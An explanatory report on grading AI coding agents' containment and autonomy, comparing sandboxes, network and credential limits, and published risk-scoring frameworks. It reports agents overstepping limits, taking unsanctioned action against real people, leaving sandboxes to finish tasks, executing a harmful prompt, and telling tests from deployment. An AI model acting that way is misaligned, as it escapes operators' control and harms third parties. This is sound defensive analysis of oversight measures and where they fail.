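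A **virtual machine** has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the rest of the computer. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a lightweight version, the microVM, in which each coding agent gets its own Linux kernel and can't access the host's processes or files outside a defined boundary. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it, as METR's *Isolation Levels* explains. In a container that would be the whole host, but in a virtual machine it would be only the agent's own system, unless the code also broke through the hypervisor. METR also uses gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the agent's requests so that they don't go directly to the host's kernel.

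How isolated an agent is can be a poor guide to what it can do over a network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends blocking connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. METR's strict setting works this way, and a test can't add addresses to its own list of allowed ones. After data left Cowork through an address that its rules correctly allowed, Anthropic began treating each allowed address as permission for everything the agent can do there. Network rules on the agent's machine also don't govern tools that run elsewhere, so METR advises counting a web search on the model provider's servers as network access.

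Credentials extend an agent's reach to other systems. A narrow credential works for only one repository or one kind of operation, and a short-lived one soon expires, so a leaked copy is less useful. Microsoft's standard identity tokens in Azure SRE Agent last about an hour, but the token in the PocketOS deletion had full permissions. Mehta and Agarwal also keep the real credentials outside the agent's machine. The agent's tools receive a placeholder, and a separate program exchanges it for the real credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one operation and one destination. METR likewise keeps its credentials for model providers out of the environment that the agent can touch.

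Spending and rate limits cap how much an agent can spend or do in a given period. If a cloud provider enforces a limit of $200 a day, an agent that nobody checks over a three-day weekend can spend at most $600. But a limit set for another purpose may be far too loose. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, lists a quota of 1,000 code executions a minute on Google's Vertex AI platform. That quota protects the platform from overload but would barely slow a harmful agent. A cap on the number of actions also doesn't limit how much harm each one can do.

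### Detecting and reversing harm

A log helps contain an agent only if a person or program reads it and stops the agent before the harm is complete. Detecting the problem and stopping the agent must together take less time than the harm does. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so an engineer alerted by phone could not have stopped it in time, but software that froze the account at the first unusual request might have.

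Detection can be fast enough if the agent has to wait for it. In some of METR's microVMs, no program can start until the system has recorded it. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another in these machines managed about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without the wait. That slows some work considerably, although the difference disappeared when METR ran 64 such loops in parallel.

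Shutdown is the usual response to an alarm. It should revoke the agent's credentials as well as stop its program, because jobs the agent has already started on other machines may otherwise keep running.

Stronger isolation can make detection harder. Companies often install security software that monitors the programs on each employee's computer. Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine to isolate it from the rest of the computer, and Anthropic's customers found that their security teams couldn't use this software to see what the agent did there. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

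Rollback returns a system to a saved state, using backups, snapshots or the version history of a repository. It is reliable only if the agent can't alter the saved copy and somebody has practised restoring it. It can't undo the leak of a password or the sending of an email, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm.

### Why there is no single strength

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, classifies isolation on three axes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025): tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping into or damaging the computer it runs on. Network isolation controls its contact with outside systems, including the internet. A label such as T0.H2.N2 gives a number for each axis, with no combined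 score.

An AISI test in July 2026 shows why the axes need separate grades. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents stayed inside their virtual machines throughout the test but took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on. An average of the host and network grades would have looked acceptable without accurately describing either kind of containment.

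The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 also separates the two, with a four-level scale for networks and another for computing. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to no external access, with the model hosted locally. The computing scale runs from an agent sharing a machine with other work to an agent on dedicated hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

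Named levels can hide these differences. METR's "strict" level normally means no privileges, a hardened kernel boundary and no internet. But a user can keep the level and still allow full internet access, or give part of the sandbox a graphics processor, which makes that part run as an ordinary container. METR has good reasons to permit both and makes users request them explicitly, but an outsider who knows only that an agent runs at "strict" can't tell whether it has internet access.

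Even containment alone may not reduce to a single number. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products on six measures, including how much of the host's kernel each one exposes. In a light test, the product that made the fewest kinds of request to the kernel, 5, also left the most kernel features associated with past attacks reachable, 12 of 14. The product with the fewest reachable features, 5 of 14, made 33 kinds of request. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to publish a combined score because operators care about different threats.

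AISI's three axes don't cover the credentials and data an agent can reach. AISI reported that in another of its tests, an agent on a restricted network identified AISI by name and inferred its operator's full name from its surroundings. The agent hadn't escaped, so neither the host grade nor the network grade would show the problem. A deployment rating should therefore add credentials and data as a fourth axis. It also needs grades for spending and rate caps, automatic stopping and recovery, because AISI designed its scheme for isolating tests rather than running a business.

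An operator has to state a claim about the deployment before choosing which of the seven grades to compare. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that such a claim can be no stronger than the weakest part of the evidence necessary to support it. The same rule works for barriers. Suppose the claim is "this agent can't send customer records to outsiders", and the agent has access to those records. An open network then defeats the claim, however good recovery is. The claim "we can undo any change to this repository" depends on recovery instead.

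### The comparison with biosafety

Biologists do rate containment on a single scale. Laboratories in the United States work at one of four biosafety levels, and the main guidance is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the CDC produces with the National Institutes of Health. Lab Manager explains that the level describes a room and its procedures, so it is a mistake to call something a "Level 3 organism". Organisms have their own risk groups. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* says these correlate with the biosafety levels but aren't equivalent to them.

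Laboratories assess the hazard first, then choose containment to match it. Guidelines reproduced by St. Norbert College base the choice on how infectious the organism is, how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads, and what work the laboratory will do. Stony Brook University tells its researchers to identify the hazards of both the organism and the procedure, such as producing aerosols or using needles, then choose a containment level and have a specialist review it. The same bacterium may therefore need stronger containment for one experiment than for another.

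For AI agents, the model's capability and tendencies correspond to the organism's hazard, and the task corresponds to the procedure. A model needs less containment when it corrects spelling in documentation than when it searches for security flaws. AISI follows this logic in its 2026 *Engineering Playbook*, which describes "matching containment to the risk of the work".

Biosafety can use a single number for containment because each level sets requirements for practices, safety equipment and the building. A laboratory must meet all three to work at that level, so excellent ventilation doesn't make up for a missing safety cabinet. A single containment level for agents would be defensible if it also set a minimum for every component, but misleading if it averaged their strengths.

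The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike a bacterium, may look for gaps in its containment. An agent's hazard can also change whenever the operator installs a new model, while a bacterium's is fairly stable. There is also no long-established catalogue of models' hazards. The University of Illinois advises laboratories to consider extra safeguards when they have too little information to judge the risk. METR similarly recommends its strict level for any test that can run at that level, as most can without changes.

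Finally, biosafety levels count the skill and habits of trained staff as part of containment, which creates a problem for a rating that also grades autonomy.

### Counting human approval only once

Human approval lowers an agent's autonomy and also blocks some of its actions, so counting it under both autonomy and containment can make a deployment look much safer than it is.

Suppose a framework scores autonomy and weakness of containment from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A deployment that scores 4 on both has a total of 16. If the operator adds an approval step, autonomy falls to 2 and the total falls to 8. If the framework also treats approval as a barrier and lowers the weakness score to 2, the total falls to 4. The framework has then counted the same approval step twice, and both improvements disappear if the approver stops reading the requests.

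Products can make it easy to confuse limits on what an agent can do with requirements that it ask first. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* offers two permission levels for the Azure SRE Agent. "Reader" gives read-only access and requires approval for actions, while "Privileged" lets the agent carry out approved actions directly. Changing the level therefore changes both what the agent can do and how often it must ask. METR suggests human approval, among other measures, to compensate for a missing kernel boundary. That may be sensible in practice, but the host grade should stay low because approval doesn't restore the boundary.

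A limit belongs under containment if it holds when no person is paying attention, and under autonomy if it doesn't. Approving requests out of habit has to count as not paying attention, because an approval step blocks the agent when the reviewer is absent but lets everything through when the reviewer approves without checking. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

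The definition of containment supplies a second condition, that the limit must sit outside the model. The table applies both.

| Measure | Outside the agent's model? | Holds if nobody pays attention? | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine, network block or enforced spending cap | Yes | Yes | Containment |
| Human approval | Yes | No | Autonomy |
| Alert that waits for a person | Yes | No | Autonomy, if someone acts on it |
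| Alarm that suspends the account automatically | Yes | Yes | Containment |
| Automatic backup the agent can't alter | Yes | Yes | Containment |
| Separate AI reviewer | Yes | Yes, with misses | Containment, at a low grade |
| Instruction in the prompt | No | Not reliably | Neither |

An **AI reviewer** is the hardest case. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to decide whether each command can run. It works at any hour, so it passes the test, even though it doesn't shorten the review horizon. Anthropic reports that it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. For overeager actions, then, the barrier failure probability (the chance that containment fails to stop a harmful action, written *c*) is about 0.17. That figure may not hold for an agent that is actively trying to get past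 the reviewer. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

An **instruction in the prompt**, such as "never delete production data", does not count as containment because it works only through the model's own behaviour. Instructions and safety training still reduce the per-step hazard, the probability that any one step is a harmful action, and a rating can credit them there. But they can fail almost completely in some circumstances. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have held.

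Some measures have to be split between the containment and autonomy ratings. The NCSC suggests blocking connections by default and, where an agent needs the internet, using a proxy that requires manual approval for anything outside agreed boundaries. The default block counts as containment and the manual approval as autonomy. The same split applies to any sandbox whose user can grant exceptions. Anthropic designed the first version of Cowork so that no component had the authority to grant an exception, because its typical user can't be expected to judge a technical command.

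Counting approvals separately from containment also makes trade-offs visible. When Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%. The agent became both better contained and more autonomous. Under a framework that treated approvals as containment, this could have counted as a loss of containment.

### Evidence for a grade

An operator shouldn't assume that a barrier exists. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Apple computers, reports anecdotal evidence that most users of coding agents don't run one. *Beyond Training* compared four large vendors and found that only OpenAI clearly offered sandboxing as a product of its own, while the others mostly gave customers guidance on building it.

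The easiest evidence to gather is a **configuration audit**, which checks what the deployment actually enforces. Microsoft's documentation for the Azure SRE Agent listed three network modes in June 2026. The default was "Unrestricted", which Microsoft recommends only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. But Mehta and Agarwal's article that August describes outbound connections as blocked by default, so an auditor who relied on it could give a high network grade to a deployment with unrestricted access. Mehta and Agarwal also suggest audit questions, including whether the agent can modify the systems that control it and whether it can use another tool to do something that was blocked.

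An audit should also check the age of the software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of the underlying isolation software typically had fixes ready on the day a flaw became public, but the fixes took from 0 to more than 471 days to reach products built on that software. A barrier graded last year may therefore have flaws that are now publicly known.

**Independent testing** is stronger evidence, because an audit can't find a flaw that nobody knows about. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark for this purpose, and its early results show that misconfigured containers don't reliably hold advanced models. A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts. If a barrier failed 3% of the time, 100 independent attempts would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 100 clean tests roughly rule out failure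 rates above 3%, which is weak assurance for an agent that will run thousands of times.

Even that assumes the agent tries as hard in the test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to use.

The **record in use** is informative mainly for widely used components. Across Anthropic's products, the standard hypervisors, kernel filters and container software held, while the parts Anthropic had built around them failed. Standard components have survived years of attacks by skilled people, so a company's home-made network filter should start with a lower grade than the virtual machine next to it. But a lack of reported flaws may only mean that nobody has looked. One product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied rests on software with no published vulnerabilities, but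 also no continuous automated testing or academic study, and they leave it unranked on that measure.

All of this evidence depends on the **assumed skill of the agent**. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude attacks that use unpublished flaws, which is reasonable for comparing products but leaves out what a very capable agent might find. The same barrier that held a weaker model may fail against its successor. Anthropic has seen its own models leave a sandbox to complete a task. AISI admitted after its July incident that it had accepted open internet access for earlier models and hadn't revisited the decision quickly enough.

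A grade based on short tests may be too high for a long run, even if the model hasn't changed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite AISI research in which models got further through a simulated attack on a company network the more computing power they could use, with no sign of levelling off.

The agent's skill affects some barriers more than others. A more capable agent may find a flaw in software isolation or an argument that persuades an AI reviewer. A credential that lacks permission to delete is less vulnerable, because the agent would have to defeat the target system's access controls or obtain a different credential. A containment grade should therefore record the model tested, its computing budget and the test date.

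### Grading the coding agent

The company could grade each axis from 0 to 3. At grade 0, the agent has no enforced limit. At grade 1, a limit is in place but nobody has checked it. At grade 2, an audit has confirmed the limit. At grade 3, independent testers have also failed to break it using an agent at least as capable as the one in use. The grades are ordinal, so they rank limits without measuring how far apart they are. Each grade needs a note of what the agent can still reach, because even a well-tested limit can allow a lot of access.

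In this example, the company has audited its isolated virtual machine but never had it tested, and the agent runs directly on the developer's laptop when it uses the developer's account.

| Axis | Isolated machine | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0: can run any code | 0: can run any code |
| Host | 2: confined to the virtual machine | 0: everything the developer can open |
| Network | 2: no connections | 0: the internet and company systems |
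| Credentials and data | 2: a copy of the repository, no production credentials | 0: production passwords and keys |
| Spending and rate caps | 2: fixed processor, memory and disk | 1: cloud limits that nobody has checked |
| Automatic stopping | 0: none | 0: none |
| Recovery | 2: the original repository is out of reach | 1: backups that nobody has tried to restore |

For the claim "the agent can't delete customer data", the relevant axes are host, network and credentials. The isolated machine gets a 2 and the developer's account gets a 0. The isolated machine also has a 0 for tools, but this doesn't lower its grade because the machine is meant to run arbitrary code. Neither setting supports the claim "the agent can't put a security hole in our product", because the company deliberately lets the finished fix out.

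The company could also choose an option between the two, Docker's sandboxes. According to the University of Cambridge's guidance, a coding agent in a sandbox on a developer's computer can access the project's files and whatever network access the current policy allows, but not the computer's other files, its running programs or any passwords that the developer hasn't passed in. Using a sandbox would raise the host and credentials grades to 1 immediately and to 2 after an audit. The network grade would depend entirely on the policy.

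Independent tests could raise the isolated machine's host and network grades to 3. If the company later switched to a more capable model, those grades would go back to 2 until someone repeated the tests with the new model.

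## Frameworks that rate both factors together

The company now has a review horizon and a set of containment grades for each setting of its coding agent. Several published frameworks combine this kind of information into one rating, some with a lookup table and others with a formula.

These frameworks differ most in how they treat containment. In some, containment is an input to the rating, so adding a sandbox lowers the agent's rating. In others, the rating comes first and determines how much containment the operator must provide, so adding a sandbox meets a requirement but leaves the rating unchanged.

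### Lookup tables

With a lookup table, the operator finds the category that describes the agent and reads off the safeguards it needs. The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has four categories, called scopes, based on both what the agent may do and how much human oversight it has. AWS illustrates them with an agent that schedules meetings.

- At scope 1 ("no agency"), a person asks the agent to find a time. It searches calendars and makes suggestions, but can't book anything.
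- At scope 2 ("prescribed agency"), it prepares the invitations and sends them only after a person approves.
- At scope 3 ("supervised agency"), a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without further approval.
- At scope 4 ("full agency"), it reads the notes of an earlier meeting, notices that people agreed to meet again and sends the invitations without anyone asking.

AWS describes safeguards in six areas: identity, memory and data, logging, controls on the agent itself (including sandboxing and isolation), operating boundaries, and coordination with other systems. The safeguards become stricter as the scope rises. Read-only service accounts and basic authentication are enough at the lower scopes, while scope 4 needs anomaly detection and automatic containment. The scope determines how much containment is required, so putting the scope 4 scheduler in a better sandbox would not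 lower its scope.

An agent that runs continuously but can only read doesn't fit neatly into a single sequence of scopes. It can't change anything, as at scope 1, but it starts its own work, as at scope 4. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, therefore splits the sequence into two axes. One is whether the agent can read, write or do both. The other is how independently it acts, which Huang calls "agency", although AWS uses that word for what an agent may do. Huang grades each axis from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two grades.

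| | Low: a person approves most or all decisions | Medium: a person oversees high-risk operations | High: a person reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Standard controls are enough for most uses that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 or 4 calls for enhanced monitoring, and a score of 6 calls for approval by the organisation's leadership. A score of 9 calls for a comprehensive security programme in which another AI system oversees the agent. Each cell also has its own list of controls. For example, Huang would limit a read-only fraud-detection agent to 100,000 queries an hour and raise an alert if it read more than 50,000 customer records in one session. An agent that changes server configurations would lose its permission to write to production after four hours.

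Huang considers the fraud agent inherently less risky than an agent that writes with human approval, because someone might approve a malicious change. But multiplication gives the fraud agent a score of 3 and the writing agent a 2, which puts the fraud agent in the stricter band, so either the judgement or the formula must be wrong.

The matrix also gives the coding agent a score of 9 in all four settings, because the agent reads and writes in each one and the reviewer always looks at the work after the agent has acted. An assessor could argue that review every ten steps is only medium agency, which would lower the score to 6. Isolating the machine would still not change the score, because the matrix records whether an agent can write but not what it can write to.

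Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, make containment part of the definition of an autonomy level. Their survey covers agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It describes autonomy as a ladder and defines each rung by three sets:

rung = (tools for reading, tools for writing, gates the agent can't bypass)

A gate might be a policy check, a human approval or a canary rollout, which applies a change to a small part of the system first. Suppose a service slows down after an update. An agent on a low rung can search the logs and summarise what changed. An agent on a higher rung can draft a fix but not apply it. An agent allowed to apply the fix must first pass the policy checks, start with a canary rollout and have a rollback ready. An agent on the top rung continuously makes changes and verifies the results.

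Bilal and colleagues combine these conditions with spending limits, evidence requirements and audit duties in an "operational assurance contract" for each rung. An agent that lacks a required gate doesn't qualify to operate on that rung, rather than just getting a worse score. This makes it hard to use one safeguard to make up for the lack of another. But human approvals and automatic checks both count as gates, so an operator would need to separate them to rate autonomy and containment independently.

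The review drew on 185 records from searches up to August 2026. It found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for the rungs that depend most on their gates, where agents change configurations or run continuously.

Nagaraj and Lee also base containment on the rating. They want financial institutions to keep a register that tiers each agent by its review horizon (the number of steps between human checks), how recoverable its mistakes are and how much it can reach. An agent that makes irreversible external payments with little review would be in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both used the same model, and would need different barriers. Theirs is the only one of these frameworks that uses a number for the review horizon.

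If containment is a requirement, an operator can't get a lower tier by claiming to have a sandbox. But the tier doesn't show whether the operator has met the requirement. Two scope 4 agents look the same in AWS's matrix even if only one has any containment, so somebody has to keep a separate record of the barriers in place.

### Multiplying four grades

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) rates AI products with this formula:

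system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Permission covers what the system can read, write or run, and impact is the most harm it could plausibly do in one incident. A tool that suggests marketing content gets 1 for every factor, so its overall score is 1. An agent that can change access policies in a live environment gets 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact.

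*Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) gives the second score as 48 and repeats the figure, but 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 is 54. No four grades from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The paper also says it uses a five-point scale, on which 48 is possible, but lists only three points. The example may be left over from an earlier version. An operator should choose a scale before comparing scores, and will also have to set cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, because the paper describes these levels only in words.

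The paper accounts for containment by having assessors lower the grades that make up the score. Narrow tool permissions, sandboxes and rollback lower the autonomy grade. Short-lived credentials and narrow access tokens lower the permission grade, and isolation, rate limits and easy rollback lower the impact grade. These lists overlap, so the same safeguard can reduce the score more than once.

Suppose an agent scores 3 on every factor, for a total of 81. The operator then restricts its access token to one repository. If the assessor lowers only the permission grade to 2, the total falls to 54. If the assessor also lowers autonomy and impact to 2, it falls to 24, even though the agent runs for just as long without review. Part of that reduction may only be the same improvement counted again, though the alliance presents the large effect of small improvements as a strength of the formula.

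Containment is also an output of the rating, because the risk level determines how many of the alliance's more than 240 control objectives apply. An operator could use a sandbox to bring an agent down to low risk, and the sandbox would then no longer be required. The alliance advises scoring a system again after every material change, which would catch this if someone treats removing the sandbox as a material change. It also advises keeping the four grades alongside the total, since two products with the same score can have very different weaknesses.

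### Adding agency to the severity of a flaw

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software security flaws, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), who chairs the project, dates the release of the current version, 0.8, to March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security vendor, still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026.

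AIVSS rates a flaw in an agent, not the whole deployment. It starts from the flaw's CVSS score, the security industry's standard measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 10. It then adds an "uplift" for the agent's characteristics and adjusts the total for mitigation:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total score for ten characteristics, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The characteristics are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is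 partial, and 0.67 if it is strong and validated.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The assistant's characteristics add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. Adding this to the CVSS score gives 7.1, which OWASP classes as High. OWASP concludes that in such cases the operator should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much.

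OWASP works through ten scenarios, all with a mitigation factor of 1.00. Under CVSS alone, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. The higher ratings may well be right for each scenario, but they give an operator less guidance about which one to fix first.

Autonomy has little influence on the score. It is one of ten characteristics, so for a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0, going from no autonomy to full autonomy adds only about 0.3 points (3 × 0.1 × 0.97). Strong mitigation multiplies the total by 0.67, which caps the score at 6.7 (Medium) however severe the flaw or autonomous the agent. OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes that no mitigation can remove all of the risk, and it calls the number provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work.

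Isolation can also lower the score in several places. An agent gets 0.5 for autonomy instead of 1 if it acts without approval only in sandboxes or non-critical systems, and 0.5 for tools if its access is narrow. CVSS also accounts for whether a flaw can affect other systems. The mitigation factor then reduces the total again. To count isolation only once, an assessor would have to decide which of these adjustments to leave out.

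### Averages and worst grades

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, rate individual actions. Their framework breaks an agent's work into actions and scores each action from 0 to 1 on a number of risk dimensions, such as privacy or human oversight. An AI model proposes the scores, and a person refines them when the model is uncertain. If an action occurs in several contexts, the framework first takes a weighted average across the contexts for each dimension. It then combines the dimensions into a "gamma score", written γ:

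γ = 100 × (sum of each dimension's weight × its score) ÷ (sum of the weights)

In the sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 gets automatic approval, one between 30 and 60 needs mitigations suited to its risks, and one above 60 goes to a person. The rating therefore sets the agent's autonomy for each action, which is useful because an agent may need supervision for deletions but not for searches.

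Because γ is an average, it can hide one severe risk. For example, an action rated on ten equally weighted dimensions might score 1.0 for irreversible data loss and 0.1 for everything else. Its γ would be 19, so the sample thresholds would approve it automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this by measuring how concentrated the risk is on a scale from 0 to 100, where this action scores 54. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the concentration is high, but an operator who automates only the thresholds will miss that warning.

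The choice of dimensions can make the dilution worse. The dimensions come from 11 governance frameworks, where accountability, transparency and fairness are among the most common topics. These matter for an agent that screens job applicants, but for one about to delete a database, a low fairness risk only lowers the average. Containment is considered afterwards as a possible mitigation, not as one of the common dimensions.

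The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is designed to prevent this kind of dilution. It grades an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy, scope of decisions, and whether actions feed into later ones
- authority to act, reach across systems, and blast radius
- memory, reversibility, and control over other agents
- sensitivity of data, risk from combining data, and routes by which data can leave

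An agent is in the highest tier if it gets a 3 on any dimension or is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. It is in the middle tier if its highest grade is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. To be in the lowest tier, it needs a 1 on every dimension and an average below 1.5.

The average never changes ARC's tier, because it can reach 1.5 only if some grade is at least 2. The worst grade and the autonomy level therefore determine the tier, although the paper says that averaging helps to distinguish low from medium risk.

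The worst-grade rule catches concentrated risks, but it produces few low ratings. The paper scores seven typical agents and puts none in the lowest tier. One is an autocomplete tool for programmers, which only makes suggestions. Under ARC's guide to coding assistants, such a tool should be in the lowest tier, but the paper rates it in the middle one because it remembers the session and sees confidential code. Liu, Saxena and Asthana, who developed ARC, accept that the rule may seem restrictive, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

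The paper's examples also show how much the grades depend on the grader. The paper describes transaction agents as making purchases and payments, which its rubric grades as a 3 for authority to act. But it gives these agents a 1, the grade for systems that only read or advise. This puts them in the middle tier, below a decision support system that gives advice based on sensitive data. Under the rubric as written, they would be in the highest tier.

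ARC treats containment partly as an input, since a barrier can lower the grades for reach, blast radius or routes for data to leave. The tier then determines further safeguards, such as a kill switch in the middle tier and outside validation in the highest. But the rubric has no criterion for whether anyone has tested a barrier, so an agent behind an untested network block could get the same grades as one behind a block that testers have failed to break.

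### A product plus a tool score

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj combine multiplication with addition:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here I is impact from 1 to 10, A is autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a tool score, not the review horizon. Each tool adds between 0.5 and 5 points to T:

| Type of tool | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Searching a company database |
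| Reads external data | 1.0 | Checking market prices |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Writing to a test database |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Sending a wire transfer |

T can't exceed 20, so the highest possible R is 38. Agents with an R of at least 28.5 are in tier 1, the riskiest. Those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in tier 2, and the rest are in tier 3. This numbering is the reverse of ARC's, in which tier 3 is the riskiest.

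Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the formula to stop a long list of harmless tools from producing a high score. Their test case is an agent that indexes documents and logs. The agent has 60 read-only tools, an impact (I) of 2 and an autonomy (A) of 1. Simply adding the tool points to I × A would give 2 + 30 = 32, close to the scores of the riskiest agents. Their formula caps the tool score at 20 and gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which is tier 3.

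The cap works for this agent, but it also hides how dangerous the tools are. Forty read-only tools and four wire-transfer tools both reach the limit of 20. The indexing agent has a higher tool score than the paper's trade-execution agent, which gets 13. Only their impact and autonomy grades distinguish the two agents.

Adding tools can raise an agent's tier if its score is near a cut-off, although Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim to prove that this can never happen. An agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and one irreversible tool scores 26, which is tier 2. Adding 13 read-only tools raises its score to 28.6 and moves it to tier 1. The claim does hold for an agent with little impact or autonomy, because tools contribute at most 8 points and tier 2 starts at 15.2.

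Autonomy affects both I and A in the formula, because the highest impact grade is described as direct write access to a trading or credit system *without human confirmation*. Adding a human check can therefore lower both. The trading agent scores 35.2 with full autonomy. If the bank lets a person stop each trade before it goes through, A drops from 5 to 2 and the score falls to 17.2, in tier 2. If the assessor also lowers the impact from 10 to 7 because of the same check, the score falls further to 13.6, in tier 3.

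The autonomy grade also limits which tiers an agent can be in. If a person must approve every action, A is 1 and the score can't exceed 14, so the agent is always in the lowest-risk tier. If a person reads the logs once a day, A is 3 and the score can't exceed 26, so the agent can never be in the highest-risk tier, even though an agent can do a great deal of damage between daily reviews.

The formula has no term for isolation or for whether a sandbox works. A sandbox can lower the score only if the assessor decides that it reduces the potential impact or makes an irreversible tool reversible. The paper uses "containment" for a different mechanism, which blocks an agent when another agent that it depends on fails a test. In a simulation with 17 agents, the mechanism blocked the six agents that depended on a failed agent and left the other ten running. This stops bad outputs from spreading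 between agents, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database.

### The coding agent under three frameworks

The bug-fixing agent shows how much these differences matter. The scores below rest on assumptions that another assessor could reasonably change.

Under *Recursive Governance*, an agent reviewed every 10 steps gets an autonomy grade of 2, because the reviewer can step in often. An agent reviewed every 500 steps gets a 3, the same grade as one whose logs are read once a day. The isolated agent has an impact of 5, since it proposes a fix and a person decides whether to use it. With the developer's account, its impact is 10, because it can change live systems without confirmation. On the isolated machine, the agent has one read-only tool and two that make reversible changes, for a tool score of 5.5. The account adds web access and two tools that make irreversible changes, for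 a score of 16.5.

Under ARC, the isolated agent scores at most 2 on everything except autonomy, because it can see and modify confidential code. Its autonomy score is 2 with a review every 10 steps and 3 with a review every 500, assuming nobody watches the long run as it happens. The developer's account exposes regulated customer data and systems that the public uses, which both score 3.

AIVSS rates a specific flaw, so this example assumes that the agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a bug report, and that this flaw has a CVSS score of 7.0 in every setting. The agent gets 1 each for control through language, unpredictability and self-modification (it runs code it has written), 0.5 each for context, opacity and memory, and 0 each for changing identities and interacting with other agents. Autonomy and tools get 0.5 each on the isolated machine and 1 each with the developer's account,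 so the factors sum to 5.5 on the isolated machine and 6.5 with the account. The threat multiplier is 0.97. The isolated machine counts as partial mitigation, because the company has audited it but never had it tested, and the developer's account counts as no mitigation.

| Setting | *Recursive Governance* | ARC | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, review every 10 steps | 8.2, lowest-risk tier | Middle tier | 7.1, High |
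| Isolated, review every 500 steps | 11.2, lowest-risk tier | Highest-risk tier | 7.1, High |
| Developer's account, review every 10 steps | 18.6, middle tier | Highest-risk tier | 8.9, High |
| Developer's account, review every 500 steps | 24.6, middle tier | Highest-risk tier | 8.9, High |

The largest disagreement is about the isolated agent that runs for 500 steps. *Recursive Governance* puts it in the lowest-risk tier, while ARC puts it in the highest, alongside an agent with production passwords. The low rating assumes that the isolation will hold for the whole run. The isolation does not lower the ARC rating, because a grade of 3 for autonomy is enough on its own to put an agent in the highest tier. The actual danger depends on how likely the isolation is to fail, and neither framework requires an estimate of that probability.

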